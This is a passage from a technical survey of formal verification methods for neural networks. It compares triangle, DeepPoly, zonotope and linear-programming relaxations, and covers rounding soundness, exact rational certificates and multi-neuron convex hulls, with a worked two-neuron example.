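If δ = 0, the third constraint gives z = 0, and then z ≥ s implies s ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes z ≤ s, so z = s. The encoding is therefore exact, but a solver may have to try both values of δ for every unstable neuron.

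Solvers avoid much of this search by first letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. To find which pairs (s, z) the relaxed constraints allow, solve the last two for δ:

z/u ≤ δ ≤ 1 − (z − s)/|l|

Since z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, the left side is at least 0 and the right side is at most 1, so a suitable δ exists exactly when the left side is no greater than the right. Multiplying that condition by |l|u and collecting the terms in z gives z(u − l) ≤ u(s − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. The relaxed encoding therefore projects exactly onto the triangle. Gokavarapu proves this by eliminating δ in a similar way.

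Suppose the true interval for s is [−3, 1], but the encoding uses −10 and 10 as safe guesses for l and u. The encoding is still exact when δ must be a whole number, but if δ can be fractional, it allows outputs up to 5 at s = 0, whereas the triangle for [−3, 1] allows at most 0.75.

### One lower line instead of two

The triangle has two lower sides, so finding the best bound for a whole network generally requires solving a linear program. If each neuron has only one lower line and one upper line, a verifier can instead substitute the lines backwards through the network, which is much faster.

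The upper line is still the chord. The lower line can be z ≥ αs for any slope α between 0 and 1, since αs is at most 0 when s is negative and at most s when s is positive. The vertical gap between the two lines is α|l| at s = l and (1 − α)u at s = u. The area between them is the width times the average of these gaps:

(u − l) · (α|l| + (1 − α)u) / 2

The area is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. The area is smallest at α = 1 if u > |l| and at α = 0 if u < |l|, and it is then (u − l) · min(u, |l|)/2. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced the verifier DeepPoly, which uses this rule. The adaptive version of CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), also uses it.

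Minimum area is only a rule of thumb. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) calls a lower line tightest if no other valid line lies above it throughout the interior of the interval. By this definition, every slope from 0 to 1 is tightest, because changing the slope raises the line on one side of the origin and lowers it on the other. The paper also reports that tighter lines can loosen a network's final bounds. α-CROWN therefore tunes the slopes by gradient descent on the network's output bounds.

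The lower slope can also affect upper bounds on the output. If a later layer multiplies z by −2, the largest value of −2z depends on the smallest value of z, and therefore on the lower line. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, give this as the reason for tuning α separately for upper and lower output bounds. They report that α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers.

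The same construction works for PReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope a instead of zero. For a between 0 and 1, the hull is the triangle with corners (l, al), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is (1 − a)|l|u/2, and the lower bound can have any slope from a to 1. Le and colleagues extended α-CROWN to PReLU to verify a decoder for images sent by radio. Switching the decoder to plain ReLUs would have lowered image quality by 1.78 to 2.22 decibels.

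### The zonotope parallelogram

A verifier that stores zonotopes can't use the triangle, because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre. It can instead enclose the graph between two parallel lines of slope λ. For λ between 0 and 1, the highest valid lower line passes through the origin. The upper line must pass on or above both (l, 0) and (u, u), so the vertical distance between the lines is at least the larger of λ|l| and (1 − λ)u. The first grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the distance is smallest when they are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). The upper line is then the chord again.

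The resulting parallelogram has area |l|u, exactly twice that of the triangle. In zonotope form, the output is

z = λs + ν + νη,  with ν = |l|u / (2(u − l)) and η in [−1, 1].

The term λs scales the neuron's existing generators, and νη adds a new one for the error. The ReLU's output therefore stays related to other neurons through shared inputs, but each unstable neuron makes the description longer. DeepZ, a zonotope verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues describe in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, reached 97% verification accuracy on a network with 88,500 hidden units when each input could change by up to 0.1. The average run took 133 seconds.

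### Comparing the areas

In the two-neuron running example, h1 ranges over [−3, 1] and h2 over [−1, 3]. DeepPoly sets α to 0 for the first neuron and to 1 for the second. Since l is negative, |l| appears in the table as −l.

| Enclosure of the graph | Area | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | (−l)u/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DeepPoly | (u − l) · min(u, −l)/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parallelogram | (−l)u | 3 | 3 |
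| Box | (u − l)u | 4 | 12 |

For neuron 1, the chord gives the upper bound z ≤ (s + 3)/4. The parallelogram's lower bound is z ≥ s/4, while DeepPoly uses z ≥ 0. Choosing α = 1 would increase the area of DeepPoly's region from 2 to 6.

The ratio of DeepPoly's area to the triangle's is 1 + min(u, |l|)/max(u, |l|). DeepPoly's area is therefore close to the triangle's when zero is near one end of the interval, and equal to the parallelogram's when zero is at the midpoint.

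A shape with a smaller area can still allow a wider range of outputs. For neuron 2, DeepPoly's line z ≥ s allows outputs down to −1, and the parallelogram allows outputs down to −0.75. The box has by far the largest area of the three shapes, but it is the only one with the correct output range, [0, 3].

Zhang and colleagues measured how the choice of lower line affects results for whole networks by comparing adaptive CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses the parallelogram's two lines. Both methods computed a lower bound on how much an image must change before the network gives it a different, randomly chosen label. On a four-layer digit classifier and a seven-layer classifier of colour photographs, each with 1,024 neurons per layer, adaptive CROWN raised this bound by 19% to 26% but took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Since both methods use the same upper line, the gain comes from the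 lower one.

### Chords and tangents for smooth functions

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, are both S-shaped. They curve upwards (convex) for negative s and downwards (concave) for positive s. A chord joining two points of a convex curve lies above the curve between them, while a tangent lies below it. For a concave curve, the two swap roles. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the rules are therefore simple:

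- For l ≥ 0, the chord is the lower bound and any tangent at a point of [l, u] is an upper bound.
- For u ≤ 0, the chord is the upper bound and any such tangent is a lower bound.

An interval that contains zero in its interior takes more care, because the chord can cross the curve. For the upper bound, Zhang and colleagues use the line that starts at the left endpoint (l, σ(l)) and touches the curve at some d ≥ 0. The touching point satisfies

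(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

This equation has no closed-form solution, so they find d by binary search. The search works because the tangent at d gets higher at l as d increases from zero. If the tangent's value at l is below σ(l), d is too small. If it is above σ(l), the tangent is already a valid upper bound. It lies above the concave part because any tangent to that part does, and it lies above the convex part because it is above both of that part's endpoints. A verifier can therefore stop the search early and keep the larger of the two remaining candidates for d, and the bound will still be sound.

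If the touching point lies beyond u, the chord is the best valid upper line. Lyu and colleagues test for this without a search by checking whether the tangent at u has a height of at least σ(l) at l. If it does, the tangent at any point from d to u is a valid upper bound. Otherwise, the chord is the upper bound. The lower bound works the same way with the two ends exchanged.

For tanh with l = −1, the touching point is at about 0.46. On the interval [−1, 2], the tangent at this point is a valid upper bound with slope 0.82. The interval [−1, 0.25] does not contain the touching point, so the upper bound there is the chord.

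The convex hull of a smooth graph usually has a curved boundary, so no pair of straight lines can match it. De Palma and colleagues note that the hull lies inside every two-line enclosure, so solving the relaxation with hulls gives bounds at least as tight as solving it with two lines. Two lines take less computation. Zhang and colleagues needed only 16% to 40% more time for networks with tanh or arctan than for ReLU networks of the same size.

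### Choosing the slope first and shifting the line

Many newer activation functions are not S-shaped. Swish is s times the sigmoid of s, and GELU, which many language models use, is s times the cumulative normal distribution at s. Both dip below zero before rising, so the chord and tangent rules for sigmoids don't apply. Verifier developers have had to either derive new rules for each function or break it into simpler operations, which loosens the bounds.

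Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, reverse the usual order. Their method, SLiR, picks a slope m first and then shifts the line up just far enough to clear the graph. The upper line is ms + b, where

b = max over s in [l, u] of (f(s) − ms).

For a lower line, the maximum becomes a minimum. In the terms of the earlier sections, b is the support function of the graph in the direction (−m, 1). Every slope gives a sound line, so a verifier can tune slopes by gradient descent without proving soundness again at each step.

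For a differentiable function f, the maximum and minimum of f(s) − ms on [l, u] each occur at l, at u, or at a point where f′(s) = m. Sigmoid and tanh have closed formulas for these points. For tanh, f′(s) = 1 − tanh²(s), so the candidates are s = ±artanh(√(1 − m)). With m = 0.5 on [−1, 2], they are about ±0.88. Comparing f(s) − ms at these points and at the two ends gives the upper line 0.5s + 0.27 and the lower line 0.5s − 0.27.

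GELU, Swish and similar functions have no such formula. For these, SLiR approximates the function with straight segments, then shifts each segment up or down until it provably bounds the function. It computes the size of the shift with the Piyavskii method, which needs only a Lipschitz constant L. This constant limits how steep the function can be. Between two sampled points, the function can't fall below the V formed by lines of slope −L and L from those points. The method repeatedly samples at the bottom of the lowest V until the remaining error is at most 0.0001 or it has used 1,000 steps. SLiR does this once, before the tuning starts. Each later shift only requires checking the ends of the segments.

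Some slopes give sound but needlessly loose bounds, because another sound line is tighter across the whole interval. Kern and colleagues prove that an upper line never needs a slope outside the range of slopes on the upper edge of the graph's convex hull. The same holds for lower lines and the lower edge. For an unstable ReLU, this leaves only the upper slope u/(u − l) and the lower slopes from 0 to 1. For tanh on [−1, 2], it leaves upper slopes from 0.07 to 0.82, which are the slopes of the valid tangents from the previous method. SLiR estimates the range from sampled points and keeps the slopes within it during tuning.

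### How well shifting works

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on image classifiers with six activation functions, using 100 images per network and skipping any the network already misclassified. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, each pixel could change by up to 8/255. SLiR started from slopes that gave a small area between the two lines, then took 20 tuning steps for each output bound. An attack algorithm also searched for counterexamples, and the number of images where it found none is the most that any verifier could prove robust. The table shows the number of MNIST images proved robust. The "best earlier" column shows the highest count among four other tools, including α-CROWN.

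| Activation | Ceiling | Best earlier | SLiR before tuning | SLiR after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | 88 | 16 | 18 | 25 |
| GELU | 92 | 73 | 72 | 75 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 11 | 81 | 86 |
| LogLog | 85 | 24 | 23 | 32 |
| Mish | 92 | 28 | 63 | 66 |
| Swish | 86 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 7.8 times as many verified properties comes from LiSHT, which is s · tanh(s). The gains are large for functions where earlier tools had only loose bounds, and small or absent for GELU and Swish, which already had good specialised methods. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, SLiR verified at most two more images than the best earlier tool, and one fewer on Swish. No tool proved anything for LiSHT on this dataset. Kern and colleagues suggest that the pre-activation intervals may have been narrower in the CIFAR-10 networks, leaving less room to tune the slopes.

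On separate sigmoid and tanh networks, the version with exact formulas verified 33 and 21 images, while α-CROWN's hand-written rules verified 33 and 20. It was slower, taking 4,966 seconds on the sigmoid network compared with 3,185 for α-CROWN. Its advantage here is mainly that it takes less programming, since 154 lines of code cover the activation functions that take 1,340 lines in α-CROWN.

Restricting the slopes mattered more than refining the Piyavskii method. Across the six MNIST networks, full SLiR verified 360 images. Using the ordinary Piyavskii method reduced the total to 356, while allowing any slope between the function's smallest and largest derivatives on the interval reduced it to 340.

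## Carrying an enclosure through many layers

In a deep network, the enclosure of one layer's outputs becomes the input set of the next layer. Verifiers mostly use one of four procedures to carry an enclosure through the layers: intervals, zonotopes, backward substitution of linear bounds, or a linear program over all of them. The procedures differ mainly in how much they record about the relations between neurons.

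### Intervals

Interval propagation stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. For an affine layer, it computes the tightest box containing the image of the incoming box, and for a ReLU, it maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a verifier that splits each weight matrix into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻. The new upper bounds are W⁺u + W⁻l + b, and the new lower bounds are W⁺l + W⁻u + b. Propagating the bounds through the whole network takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

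Intervals lose every relation between neurons. For the running example, they give the box with y1 in [0, 1] and y2 in [0, 3], which has an area of 3 and is too loose to prove P1.

### Zonotopes

Zonotope propagation stores a centre and a matrix of generators, with one row per neuron and one column per factor, an unknown number between −1 and 1. The first factors represent uncertainty in the inputs, and every unstable ReLU adds another for its approximation error.

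In the running example, the factors β1 and β2 are simply x1 and x2. Enclosing each ReLU in its parallelogram gives

y1 = 1/8 + x1/4 − x2/4 + 3η1/8

y2 = 9/8 + 3x1/4 + 3x2/4 + 3η2/8

where η1 and η2 are the error factors. The four generators form six pairs, whose determinants have absolute values that sum to 81/64. The area is four times that, or about 5.06, which is larger than the area of the box. Much of the excess lies where an output is negative, since the zonotope allows both y1 and y2 to fall to −0.75.

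PyRAT therefore runs interval propagation alongside its other methods and intersects the results. In this example the intersection has an area of about 2.53. But it isn't a zonotope, so a zonotope method can pass the tighter intervals to the next layer but not the intersection itself.

The procedure loses precision in two ways. The parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle, and the procedure treats the errors of different neurons as independent, although they all depend on the same inputs. The amount of computation grows with the number of factors, k. Multiplying an n × n weight matrix by a generator matrix with k columns takes about n²k operations, and k can grow by n at every layer, so m layers take on the order of m²n³ operations in the worst case. PyRAT can merge factors to keep k below a limit, but this makes the enclosure looser.

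### Substituting linear bounds backwards

DeepPoly and CROWN store two lines for each neuron, one below its activation function and one above. To find an upper bound on a linear function of the outputs, they work from the output back to the input:

1. Replace each neuron's output by its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear expression in the pre-activations.
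2. Replace the pre-activations by the affine map that produces them, and collect the coefficients. This step is exact.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then take the largest value over the input box.

For P1, the verifier needs the maximum of y1 − y2. DeepPoly's upper line for the first neuron is (h1 + 3)/4, and its lower line for the second is h2. Substituting both gives

y1 − y2 ≤ (h1 + 3)/4 − h2 = −0.5 − 0.75x1 − 1.25x2,

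which is at most 1.5 on the input box. Stopping at the pre-activations and inserting their intervals would have given 2. Going all the way back to the inputs is better because h1 and h2 share them.

The points (y1, y2) that satisfy DeepPoly's four lines for some input form a hexagon with area 3.125 and corners (0, −1), (0.5, −1), (1, 1), (1, 1.5), (0.5, 3) and (0, 3). Also running interval propagation gives the bound y2 ≥ 0, which cuts the area to 2.5.

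The bounding lines at a neuron depend on its pre-activation interval, so the verifier must run a backward pass for every layer before it can bound the output. The pass that starts at layer k goes through k layers and multiplies n × n matrices at each one. Zhang and colleagues give the total for m layers of n neurons as O(m²n³). Luna, LeCates and Wu's C++ verifier, runs interval propagation first so that it can skip the backward pass for any layer whose intervals are already exact and for neurons whose sign is already known.

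Back-substitution keeps only one of the triangle relaxation's two lower sides. It also picks each neuron's line by the sign of one coefficient, regardless of the other neurons' values.

### Linear programs over all layers

A linear program can use all three sides of every triangle at once. Its variables are the network's inputs and the pre-activation and output of every neuron. The affine layers become equations, each unstable ReLU contributes the three inequalities of its triangle, and the solver maximises the linear function needed to check the property.

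For the running example, the set of outputs that these constraints allow is a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (0.75, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1.5), (0.5, 3) and (0, 3). It has area 2.5 and is the same set that DeepPoly's lines give together with y2 ≥ 0. The corner (0.75, 0) comes from the input (0, −1), where both pre-activations are zero and the true output is (0, 0). At h1 = 0, the first triangle allows y1 to be anything up to 0.75. At h2 = 0, the second allows y2 = 0. No constraint links the two neurons' errors, so y1 can be at its highest while y2 is at its lowest. The largest y1 − y2 is then 0.75, and the linear program also fails to prove P1.

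This surplus would grow in a deeper network. Suppose a second layer had a neuron that computes max(0, y1 − y2). Its true output is always zero, but the linear program would give it an upper bound of 0.75, treat it as unstable, and relax it with another triangle.

| Enclosure | Area | Range of y1 | Range of y2 | Bound on y1 − y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output set | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 3] | 0 |
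| Triangles with linear programming | 2.5 | [0, 1] | [0, 3] | 0.75 |
| Box | 3 | [0, 1] | [0, 3] | 1 |
| DeepPoly, no extra intervals | 3.125 | [0, 1] | [−1, 3] | 1.5 |
| Zonotope | 5.06 | [−0.75, 1] | [−0.75, 3] | 1.25 |

The zonotope has the largest area but a better bound for P1 than DeepPoly, and the plain box beats both.

Computing bounds with linear programs is slow mainly because so many are needed. Constructing a neuron's triangle requires its pre-activation interval, and finding the tightest interval the relaxation allows takes two linear programs, one for each end. A network with a million neurons therefore needs about two million linear programs before the verifier can start checking the output.

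### Star sets and constrained zonotopes

Some verifiers use star sets or constrained zonotopes to store the same constraints layer by layer instead of building one large program. A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose factors must satisfy linear constraints. Koller and colleagues note that it can represent any convex polytope.

At an unstable ReLU with pre-activation h and output y, PyRAT keeps the zonotope's parallelogram and adds the constraints y ≥ h and y ≥ 0, which cut the parallelogram down to the triangle. The running example therefore again gives the hexagon of area 2.5. A layer with p unstable neurons adds p factors and 2p constraints.

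Finding the range of a neuron now means solving a linear program over the factors. Lemesle and colleagues wanted to avoid this because solvers slow down as constraints accumulate, and because most solvers don't control their rounding errors. They use Lagrange multipliers instead. Suppose the verifier wants the smallest value of c + Σⱼ gⱼεⱼ, where each factor εⱼ lies in [−1, 1] and the constraints are bₖ + Σⱼ aₖⱼεⱼ ≥ 0. For any multipliers λₖ ≥ 0, that smallest value is at least

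c − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |gⱼ − Σₖ λₖaₖⱼ|.

This holds because subtracting λₖ times a non-negative quantity can only lower the objective. The resulting function is linear on a cube, so its minimum has a closed-form expression. In the running example, the unconstrained zonotope gives y2 ≥ −0.75. Giving the constraint y2 ≥ 0 a multiplier of 1 cancels every term and raises the bound to the exact value, 0.

Lemesle and colleagues improve the multipliers by gradient ascent. The best multipliers give the same bound as the linear program. Any others give a looser but still valid bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent at any time. Their verifier, PyRAT, came second in VNN-COMP 2024.

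Koller and colleagues use constraints on the factors for a different purpose, which is to shrink the input set. Their method starts from the unsafe outputs and works out which inputs could lead to them. In the running example, the zonotope gives

y1 − y2 = −1 − x1/2 − x2 + 3(η1 − η2)/8.

The error terms add at most 0.75, so P1 can fail only where x1/2 + x2 < −0.25. This region has an area of 1.5, compared with 4 for the whole input box. The verifier can discard the other inputs and compute a tighter enclosure for those that remain. The new enclosure omits some of the network's safe outputs but still contains every unsafe one.

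However, repeating this step with a box around the remaining inputs never proves P1. On the edge x2 = −1, the two pre-activations are equal, and the independent error terms always allow y1 to exceed y2. Koller and colleagues combine the refinement with splitting, which makes neurons stable and so removes such obstacles.

### The limit of relaxing neurons separately

By 2019, researchers had published many verifiers of this kind. Some looked quite different, but Salman and colleagues showed that they all fit one framework. The verifier replaces each activation function with a convex function below it and a concave function above it, then minimises a linear function of the output under these constraints. The framework covers DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, which all use a pair of lines as the bounds. Wong and Kolter's method, which bounds the dual of the linear program, performs the same backward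 substitution but derives it differently.

The tightest bounds on an activation function within the framework are the greatest convex function below it and the smallest concave function above it. For ReLUs, these are the sides of the triangle, so no method in the framework can give tighter bounds than the linear program with triangles, provided that the program also uses the tightest pre-activation intervals the framework can give.

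A verifier can also skip the relaxation and optimise multipliers attached to the network's original, non-convex equations, as an earlier paper by Dvijotham and colleagues proposed. Salman and colleagues proved that this gives exactly the same bound as the relaxation. Their proof applies when no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same pre-activation, which covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over separate windows. They called the common limit a "convex relaxation barrier".

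They then compared three methods to measure how much verifiers could still improve before reaching the barrier. LP-ALL solves the full set of linear programs, two for every hidden neuron and one for every wrong label. LP-LAST solves only the final programs and takes its intervals for the hidden neurons from Wong and Kolter's fast method. LP-GREEDY uses the fast method throughout. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

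One experiment bounded the share of MNIST test images that a network misclassifies, or can be made to misclassify by a small change to every pixel. A gradient-based attack gave a lower bound. An exact mixed-integer solver ran for up to an hour per problem, and its result is a range where it ran out of time. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

| Training | Change per pixel | Attack | Exact solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
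|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first row, solving the linear programs exactly lowers the bound by about 9 percentage points. The bound is still at least 13 points above the true error, and no method within the framework can remove that gap. The gap is much smaller for networks trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, and the exact solver always finished in time on those networks.

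The other experiment, on the smallest change that flips a label, produced the ratios of 1.5 to 5 reported earlier. It used only ten images from each dataset because LP-ALL was slow. Neither LP-ALL nor LP-LAST came close to closing the gap. On MNIST, the ratio fell below 1.5 only for the networks trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 for every network.

These networks were small, but larger ones are unlikely to do better because looseness tends to accumulate with depth. Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness. The verifier relaxes each layer over a box, which ignores how the pre-activations within the layer are related. Loose intervals in early layers produce looser ones later. Every unstable ReLU also adds error. Methods that link several neurons, use semidefinite constraints or split on the sign of a neuron each address at least one of these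 sources, and all fall outside the framework.

### Tight neurons and loose outputs

Shrinking the relaxation of one neuron cannot worsen the linear program's bound, because it only removes points from the program's feasible set. Back-substitution has no such guarantee, because it allows only one lower line per neuron.

The running example shows how large the effect can be. Give the second neuron the lower line y2 ≥ αh2, with α between 0 and 1. Back-substitution then gives

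y1 − y2 ≤ 0.75 + |0.25 − α|.

DeepPoly's area rule chooses α = 1, which gives a bound of 1.5, while α = 0 gives 1. The best slope, α = 0.25, gives 0.75, the same bound as the linear program. The area between the neuron's lines is 5 at this slope, compared with 2 for DeepPoly's choice.

A looser pre-activation interval can even lead to a tighter output bound. If the verifier used [−4, 3] for h2 instead of the exact interval [−1, 3], DeepPoly's area rule would give α = 0, and the bound on y1 − y2 would improve from 1.5 to 1.

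The same thing happens with S-shaped functions such as tanh. On the interval [−1, 2], the upper line with the least area is the tangent at the midpoint, s = 0.5. It allows outputs up to 1.64, although tanh never exceeds 1. The tangent at s = 2 allows outputs only up to 0.96, so it is much better if the next layer uses this neuron alone. But if other neurons depend on the same inputs, the neuron's output z may appear in a combination such as z − 0.8s. The midpoint tangent then gives an upper bound of 0.08, while the tangent at s = 2 gives 1.55. The tightest line for the network therefore depends on the weights that follow the neuron, and no rule based on the neuron alone can always choose it.

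The computed interval is also usually wider than the range of values the neuron can actually take, so a line chosen to fit well over the whole interval may fit badly over that range. The verifier DualApp therefore estimates a second, inner interval from sampled inputs or by gradient descent. It chooses lines that are tight on the inner interval but still valid on the outer one, so a poor estimate affects precision but not soundness.

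α-CROWN tunes its slopes on the output bound instead. Luna, released in 2026, gives each backward pass its own set of slopes and adjusts them all together. Only the output bound counts towards the objective, so the optimiser is free to loosen an intermediate interval if the output bound improves. LeCates and Wu found this risky, since a looser interval can make more neurons unstable and the damage can spread. Luna therefore always computes with the tightest interval found so far for each neuron. It still passes gradients through as if it had not made this replacement, because otherwise the slopes behind a temporarily loose interval could never recover.

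LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the standard Python implementation of α-CROWN, on 11 benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025. Both tools took 20 optimisation steps. On CPUs with a 300-second limit, Luna returned bounds for 1,974 of the 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA for 1,887, whether or not those bounds proved the property. Luna's average output intervals were narrower on five sets, equal on four and slightly wider on two. The largest improvement was about 10%, on a set of networks that approximate controllers. On GPUs, both tools returned bounds for every problem, and Luna was usually two to three times as fast.

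### Rounding errors

Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic. Computers typically use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. If a verifier rounds an upper bound down, the true value may lie just outside the computed enclosure. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees, like those of many leading tools, hold only up to rounding errors.

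Outward rounding solves this problem by rounding every lower bound towards −∞ and every upper bound towards +∞, so the computed interval always contains the exact one. This is simple for interval propagation, but in back-substitution the coefficients of the lines are also rounded. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for GPUs from *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), therefore replaces each coefficient with a small interval, which doubles the memory requirement and more than doubles the number of operations. PyRAT also rounds outwards on CPUs, but it cannot change the rounding direction on GPUs, so users lose the guarantee there.

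The extra width is tiny, and it matters only when a property has almost no slack. P1 has none at all, so a single outward rounding could defeat an otherwise exact proof. (The numbers in the running example happen to be exact in binary.)

Outward rounding guarantees that the bounds contain the network's exact mathematical output. The deployed network also rounds, so its output may differ. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that correct bounds on the exact output need not contain the deployed network's output. A different order of operations is enough to cause a mismatch. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluates to 0 from left to right. A verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that the deployed program returns.

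Interval propagation covers the deployed output if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order and precision. However, parallel hardware often changes the order from one run to the next. GPUPoly widens its sums to allow for different orders, but Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound when the order could change, and every tool they tested failed at least one of their tests.

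### Exact rational certificates

Another approach is to let the verifier use inexact arithmetic and then check its conclusion in exact arithmetic. Gokavarapu describes such a system for ReLU networks. To prove an upper bound on a linear function, the verifier supplies a non-negative rational multiplier for each inequality it used. The checker multiplies the inequalities by these numbers, adds them up and confirms that the sum is the claimed bound. This check does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

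The linear program's bound of 0.75 for the running example has a certificate with four multipliers.

| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| y1 − h1/4 ≤ 3/4 | Upper side of the first triangle | 1 |
| h2 − y2 ≤ 0 | Lower side of the second triangle | 1/4 |
| −y2 ≤ 0 | Lower side of the second triangle | 3/4 |
| −x2 ≤ 1 | Input box | 1/2 |

Adding the weighted inequalities and substituting the definitions of h1 and h2 gives y1 − y2 + 1/2 ≤ 5/4, so y1 − y2 ≤ 3/4. The second and third rows combine to give y2 ≥ h2/4, which is the lower line with the best slope for back-substitution. Tuning that slope is the same problem here as finding the multipliers.

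The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that a certificate of this form exists whenever a linear bound follows from a consistent set of rational inequalities. A similar certificate proves that a set of inequalities has no solution, as when no input in a region can violate the property. Its multipliers must make the left sides cancel and the right sides add up to a negative number. Gokavarapu proves that at most d + 1 of these multipliers need to be nonzero, where d is the number of variables, however many inequalities the verifier generates.

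According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time needed to check a certificate is linear in the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. But a certificate proves the final bound only if the inequalities it starts from hold. The upper side of each triangle depends on the neuron's pre-activation interval, so in a deep network those intervals need certificates too, layer by layer.

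A floating-point solver's output may also need correcting before it can serve as a certificate. If the solver returns 0.2499999 instead of 1/4, the terms fail to cancel exactly, and Gokavarapu's checker would reject the result. One remedy is to recover the exact fraction. Another is to bound the leftover terms using the known range of each variable, as the absolute values do in PyRAT's formula. This makes the bound slightly looser but keeps it valid.

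Neither of the two papers on rational certificates measures speed on large networks, and their worked examples are small enough to check by hand. Marabou, the successor to Katz and colleagues' solver, also produces proofs but is less exact. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. A checker that computes exactly is more reliable but slower. *TorchLean* (2026) repeats the steps of interval and CROWN certificates inside Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and accepts a bound only if it matches the recomputed one.

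## Enclosing several neurons of a layer jointly

A linear program that relaxes each neuron separately encloses the running example's outputs in a hexagon of area 2.5 and allows y1 − y2 to reach 0.75. The convex hull of the output set, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), has an area of 1.5 and proves P1. A linear program could use this triangle as easily as the hexagon, so the restriction to convex sets does not explain why the hexagon fails to prove P1.

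The hexagon is too large for two reasons. Each triangle relaxation uses only the neuron's pre-activation, not the individual inputs that determine it, and nothing links the errors of the two neurons. A verifier can account for the individual inputs one neuron at a time, but linking the errors requires inequalities that contain the outputs of several neurons.

### One neuron and all its inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) describes the convex hull of one ReLU over its whole input vector. For a neuron y = max(0, w·x + b) on a box of inputs, this is the hull of the points (x, y). Its lower faces are the familiar y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b. The upper faces, which are new, depend only on the neuron's outputs at the corners of the box, because the ReLU of an affine function is convex and so never exceeds the corresponding weighted average of its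 corner values.

To find an upper face, start at the corner of the box where the pre-activation is lowest. Move one input at a time to the other end of its interval, until the pre-activation is at its highest. Let gᵢ be the rise in the neuron's output when input i moves. For any point x of the box, let tᵢ be the fraction of its interval that input i has covered, from 0 at the starting end to 1 at the other. An unstable neuron outputs 0 at the starting corner, and each order of moves then gives a valid inequality:

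y ≤ g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + … + gₙtₙ

There are n! orders for n inputs, but many of them give the same inequality. Moves that leave the pre-activation negative don't change the output, so they have gᵢ = 0. One move brings the pre-activation to zero or beyond, and every later move raises the output by |wᵢ| times the length of that input's interval. The inequality therefore depends only on which input brings the pre-activation to zero or beyond and which inputs move after it. The number of different inequalities is still exponential in the worst case. With n non-zero weights, it lies between n and ⌈n/2⌉ · C(n, ⌈n/2⌉), and this upper bound is 1,847,560 for 20 inputs.

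The second neuron of the running example, with h2 = x1 + x2 + 1, has two upper faces. Its output is 0 at the corner (−1, −1), 1 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and 3 at (1, 1). Whichever input moves first raises the output by 1, and the other raises it by 2. With t1 = (x1 + 1)/2 and t2 = (x2 + 1)/2, the two inequalities are

y2 ≤ t1 + 2t2 and y2 ≤ 2t1 + t2.

Their average is y2 ≤ 3(h2 + 1)/4, the upper side of the triangle relaxation. The new inequalities therefore imply the triangle relaxation and are tighter almost everywhere. At the input (1, −1), for example, they limit y2 to at most 1, its true value, while the triangle allows values up to 1.5.

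For the first neuron, the pre-activation rises from −3 to −1 to 1, so only the last move raises the output. The inequalities are y1 ≤ (1 + x1)/2 and y1 ≤ (1 − x2)/2. At the input (0, −1), where the triangles allowed the largest violation of P1, they lower the upper bound on y1 from 0.75 to 0.5.

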